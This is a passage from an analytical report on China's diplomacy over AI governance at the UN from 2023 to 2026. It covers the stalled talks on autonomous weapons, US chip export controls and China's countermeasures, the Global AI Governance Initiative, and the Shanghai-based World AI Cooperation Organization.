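The text was then cut back on the last night, as the majority offered one concession after another, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The planned treaty became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028 to do so, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

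In 2023, Guterres told the Council that he wanted states to finish negotiations by 2026, a target they missed by a wide margin. ABC News instead describes 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations.

Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns on the laws of war, and he sympathizes with the treaty's supporters. He blames Russia and the United States for the outcome and does not mention China. The activists whom ABC News quotes blame the same two countries. So China does not appear to have led the resistance, but the result suits its stated position well. China has no new legal duties, the question of definitions remains open, and the talks will continue in the forum it prefers. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the convention's members a year earlier, called the convention's role "irreplaceable". The consensus rule gives China the same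 veto that Russia used.

### What Ma and Fu added

Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu was more explicit about weapons than Zhang, who had spoken only of machines killing. At the open debate of September 2025, Ma asked states to "prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the English interpretation. To do that, states would have to limit the weapons' development as well as their use. Ma also asked major countries in particular to prevent an arms race, a demand from the 2021 paper that Zhang had left out.

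The words "without human intervention" weaken this somewhat. They closely match the second trait in China's 2022 test, which requires that nobody intervenes at any stage, so a drone whose operator can recall it would probably be allowed. Ma did not ask for a treaty. The official summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), omits the sentence about weapons and has only a general line about peaceful use and control.

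Fu Cong went further in one respect at the Security Council's high-level meeting of 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of his speech, he opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or for deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian facilities. He also asked states to avoid strategic miscalculation and arms races, and to ensure that humans always make the final decision.

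The passage on civilians brought the substance of humanitarian law into China's statement, whereas Zhang had only warned in general terms against misuse. It imposed nothing new, because the law already forbids such attacks with any weapon. The demand about the final decision could matter more, depending on which decision Fu meant, which Xinhua's report does not make clear. If a person must approve each target, the demand would rule out drones that pick their own targets, and China would have moved well beyond its 2022 test. If a commander only has to approve the launch, almost every autonomous weapon now in development would meet the demand.

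Fu spoke on the subject again on 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva conference ended. Guterres told the Council that day that "killer robots must have no place in our future", Global Issues reported. Fu warned that AI and unmanned systems could escalate conflicts, and asked states to respect the UN Charter and "relevant international law". Xinhua's English account mentions neither a treaty on autonomous weapons nor the talks that had just failed to produce one.

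## Whom did China accuse of seeking technological hegemony, and what did it want instead?

Zhang almost certainly meant the United States, though he did not name it. According to the UN Security Council's English record, he said under his principle on fairness that "certain developed countries" seek technological hegemony, build "exclusive small clubs", "maliciously obstruct" other countries' technology on various pretexts, and put up artificial barriers. Under his next principle, on openness, he again opposed exclusive clubs, along with "decoupling and disconnection". DeLaurentis, speaking for the United States, did not respond to any of this.

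### One country or several?

The Chinese phrase for the accused is *gebie fada guojia*. *Gebie* means "individual" or "a very few", and Chinese nouns do not change for number, so Zhang could have meant one developed country or a handful. This is why the AGORA copy of Zhang's remarks uses the singular and the UN record uses the plural. Chinese state media also differed, with the broadcaster CGTN using the plural and the Xinhua report in China Daily using the singular.

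The singular is probably closer to what Zhang meant. Chinese officials often say *gebie guojia* when they mean the United States, and his argument makes most sense if one country seeks hegemony and recruits others into its club. The plural also blames the countries it recruited, which in July 2023 would have included Japan, a Council member that was about to restrict its own exports of chipmaking machines.

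### The phrase that English readers missed

Zhang's principle on openness pointed to the United States much more clearly in Chinese than in English. In the UN Security Council's Chinese record, he opposed every form of *xiaoyuan gaoqiang*, "small yard, high wall". This is the usual Chinese translation of "small yard, high fence", which US officials used for their own policy. Both English versions replace it with "exclusive clubs".

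They also use "clubs" for the *xiao quanzi*, or "small circles", in the accusation, so in English Zhang appears to make the same complaint twice. In Chinese he made two different complaints, one about countries forming a closed group and the other about the American practice of restricting technology. "Disconnection" is also vague. The Chinese *duanlian* means "breaking chains", in this case supply chains.

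Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks popularised the American phrase "small yard, high fence" in a 2018 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that the government should choose the few technologies that really matter to national security, protect those strictly, and leave other trade and research alone. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used the phrase to describe official policy in October 2022 and again in April 2023, in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He meant it as a promise to keep the restrictions narrow, but Chinese officials quote it as an admission that the United States is shutting China out.

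### The chip controls

On 7 October 2022, five days before Sullivan first used the phrase, the US Commerce Department imposed the controls that Zhang most likely had in mind. Companies now needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and the department would normally refuse it. The rule applied to civilian buyers as well as the army. It also covered many chips made outside the United States with American technology, and restricted exports of the machines for making advanced chips.

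Developers train large AI models on thousands of linked chips, so the rule was based on both how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with a chip for China that calculated as fast as its restricted A100 but exchanged data more slowly, so it needed no licence. A year later, the department closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test.

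The United States needed help to keep chipmaking machines out of China, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the most important ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and the Dutch government had already kept those out of China. In June 2023 the government announced that ASML would also need a licence to export some less advanced models from September. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment from 23 July, five days after Zhang spoke. Neither government named China in its rules, but both acted after talks with Washington, and this arrangement is the best match for Zhang's "exclusive small clubs".

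### Were the controls about security or staying ahead?

The US government argued that advanced chips would help China's army design weapons, plan operations and build autonomous systems, and help its police monitor people. It did not trust Chinese companies to keep the chips in civilian use, since official Chinese policy encourages them to share technology with the army. In his Brookings speech, Sullivan said the controls covered only "a narrow slice of technology" and denied that they amounted to a blockade.

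China's reply is that treating a general-purpose technology as a weapon harms everyone else who depends on it. Fu Cong developed this argument before the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Xinhua's Chinese report. He said every state had the right to choose AI products according to its needs and the market. He argued that forcing countries to take sides would split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together, which would itself be a security risk. Zhang did not make this argument in 2023 and only called the obstruction malicious.

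The military argument has merit, because the same chips can train a chatbot or a targeting system, and the seller cannot check which. For the same reason, the controls can work only if they also hold back civilian companies. Sullivan had gone further in September 2022, three weeks before the rules came out. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in technologies such as advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That is close to what China means by technological hegemony. Sullivan's stated reason was still security, and Zhang gave no evidence of malice.

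The claim that the controls are narrow has become harder to defend. In October 2023 the United States extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, to stop buyers there from passing chips on to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. That condition is hard to reconcile with the security argument, because giving the government a share of the revenue does not make the chips less useful to an army.

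The latest rule tightened the controls again. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been using data centres abroad to run chips that they could not import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access entirely. So Zhang was right that the controls can slow commercial development, whatever their purpose.

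He is less convincing when he presents this as a problem for developing countries in general. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister told the same meeting that data, computing power, electricity and skills were unevenly distributed around the world. Polyanskiy of Russia said that only 25 per cent of people in low-income countries had internet access, against 89 per cent in Europe, and that a smartphone cost more than 40 per cent of an average monthly income in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Lifting the chip controls would solve none of these problems and would mainly help China, which already has the companies and data centres to use the chips.

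### China's own barriers

On 3 July 2023, fifteen days before Zhang condemned technological barriers, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, citing national security. Both metals are used in chips and other electronics, and China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium.

China later used such controls much as the United States does. It banned exports of both metals to the United States in December 2024. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. It would decide case by case on requests involving advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with Washington, China suspended the ban and the October rules for a year.

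China also restricts foreign technology at home. In May 2023 the government told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, because of what it called serious security problems. Its rules on generative AI let regulators have foreign services blocked for not complying with Chinese law.

China can fairly describe the metal controls as retaliation, since the United States restricted chip exports first. That defence does not cover its internet censorship, which began long before the chip restrictions. By restricting exports on national security grounds, China has also accepted the principle behind the American controls, even if it disputes their extent.

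### Where the word "monopoly" came from

Zhang did not use the word "monopoly", though summaries of the speech sometimes say he condemned AI monopolies. The closest remark in the meeting's record is Polyanskiy's complaint that "a handful of major platforms and States" dominate the wealth from innovation. Zhang later criticised the role of companies in the United States, telling a Chinese advisory body that many aspects of AI there were controlled "at the corporate level", according to Zhao's *China’s UN envoy calls for ‘forward-looking’ AI research and regulation*.

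The monopoly wording is from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced at a forum in Beijing in October 2023. Zhang (2023) sent the text to Guterres with *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* and asked him to circulate it to the General Assembly. In the initiative, China opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The second term is China's usual name for sanctions and similar restrictions that a country imposes without UN approval.

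The timing made it fairly obvious that the target was the United States, which had tightened its chip controls on 17 October, while the forum was under way. China's Commerce Ministry protested the next day, Global Times reported. But the Initiative was probably not a response to that particular decision, because governments do not usually draft such documents overnight.

Zhang had accused a country of seeking hegemony. The Initiative's reference to "monopolies" made the complaint more precise by identifying the means. When one country's companies are the only suppliers of something essential, its government can hold other countries back by banning sales to them. Nvidia's chips and ASML's machines are the obvious examples, though China's gallium is another. The Initiative contained no plan for breaking up monopolies, except perhaps its call for developers to release AI under open-source terms.

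The Initiative does not use the word "hegemony" or refer to "certain developed countries". China presumably wanted other governments to endorse the text, and many would have hesitated to sign an attack on the United States. The Initiative does say that countries should have equal rights to develop AI whatever their "social system", so that Communist rule would be no reason to exclude China. It also asks suppliers to obey the laws of every country where they offer AI products. Under these terms, China could demand access to foreign technology and still block a chatbot that broke its censorship rules.

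### What role for the UN?

Zhang wanted the UN to play a "central coordinating role". This is a fairly modest role, since the UN could bring governments together and reconcile their plans without inspecting or licensing anyone's AI.

VOA's *UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that Secretary-General Guterres wanted a "new United Nations entity" for AI. Zhang said many of Guterres's proposals "deserve our study." This committed China to nothing, but it was friendlier than the response from Russia's Polyanskiy, who opposed any supranational body to oversee AI and said no country should impose its rules beyond its own borders.

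Zhang also avoided the dispute over whether the Council or the full UN membership should take the lead. His appeal for developing countries to have more "decision-making power" suited Brazil and Ghana, which preferred the full membership. His idea of a study also gave the Council a role. China gives up little by supporting both, since it has a veto in the Council and can usually find many allies in the General Assembly.

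Within three months, China moved closer to Guterres's position. In July, Zhang had cited an earlier promise to promote an "international mechanism" in which all countries could take part. The October Initiative supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but did not specify what powers it should have.

The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, in which governments and others discuss how to govern it. Neither body has the power to regulate. Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called their creation "a significant step forward". At the Council's debate in September 2025, members still disagreed on whether to centralise governance or leave it to each country, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

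### A resolution that Washington could support

China's clearest success at the UN was in promoting help for poorer countries. On 1 July 2024, the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building, meaning the training, equipment and institutions a country needs to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to China Daily, which dates the resolution to June. China followed it with an action plan and a "group of friends", an informal group of states that promotes capacity-building at the UN.

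The United States supported the resolution, and it would have been very unlikely to support a text that condemned its chip controls. At the Council's meeting in December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken cited the resolution when he said that the United States wanted to make the benefits of AI more widely available. The two governments could agree on training engineers in poor countries while disagreeing about which chips those engineers could sell to China. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so neither government had to change its policies.

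At the same meeting, Fu Cong returned to the complaint about clubs, opposing "small circles targeting certain countries" and a few countries writing rules and imposing them on the rest. His charge was broader than Zhang's because it concerned who makes the rules for AI as well as who may buy the technology. In September 2026 he added that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

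On 24 November 2026, five days after the new American rule took effect, Fu warned the Council against technological barriers, "bloc confrontation" and "overstretching the concept of national security", Xinhua reported. The warning may not have been a reply to the rule, which Xinhua's report does not mention. Xi had used the same words about national security in July, when Fortune (2026) already described them as a longstanding Chinese complaint.

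### Does the Shanghai organisation fit the call for a central UN role?

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026); The Next Web also lists Serbia, Cuba and Belarus. The United States is not a member.

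The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that "follows the purposes of the UN Charter", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). China Economic Review, citing the Chinese business magazine Caixin, places it outside the UN system.

China sees no conflict between the organisation and its support for the UN. When Fu praised the organisation in September 2026, he also called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI worldwide, and he invited more countries to join the organisation, which he called an open platform. Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN needs other bodies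 if it is to coordinate, and it already works alongside many it does not control. Britain's AI safety summit and the Group of Seven's work on AI were also outside the UN, and both began with far fewer governments than the UN's 193.

Membership is also open to all sovereign states, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. If that holds in practice, the organisation is not the kind of exclusive club Zhang condemned.

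The argument against is that in 2023 China wanted governments to discuss a new institution within the UN, where every member state could have taken part from the start. It then set up its own organisation with 29 founders, about 15 per cent of the UN's membership. Countries that join later will have to accept an agreement that others wrote, and Fu had accused a small number of countries of writing rules for others. Guterres's presence does not remove this objection, since he also said "every nation needs a seat at the table" in the speech welcoming the organisation.

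At the conference where China launched the organisation, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If the organisation concentrates on this kind of help, it will support the UN's capacity-building work and may well do more for poor countries than another UN declaration. But under its agreement, the organisation also aims to promote "global governance". If it issues technical standards that its members adopt instead of any the UN might agree, it will compete with the UN for the central role that Zhang asked the UN to play, and add to the split in standards that Fu warned about.
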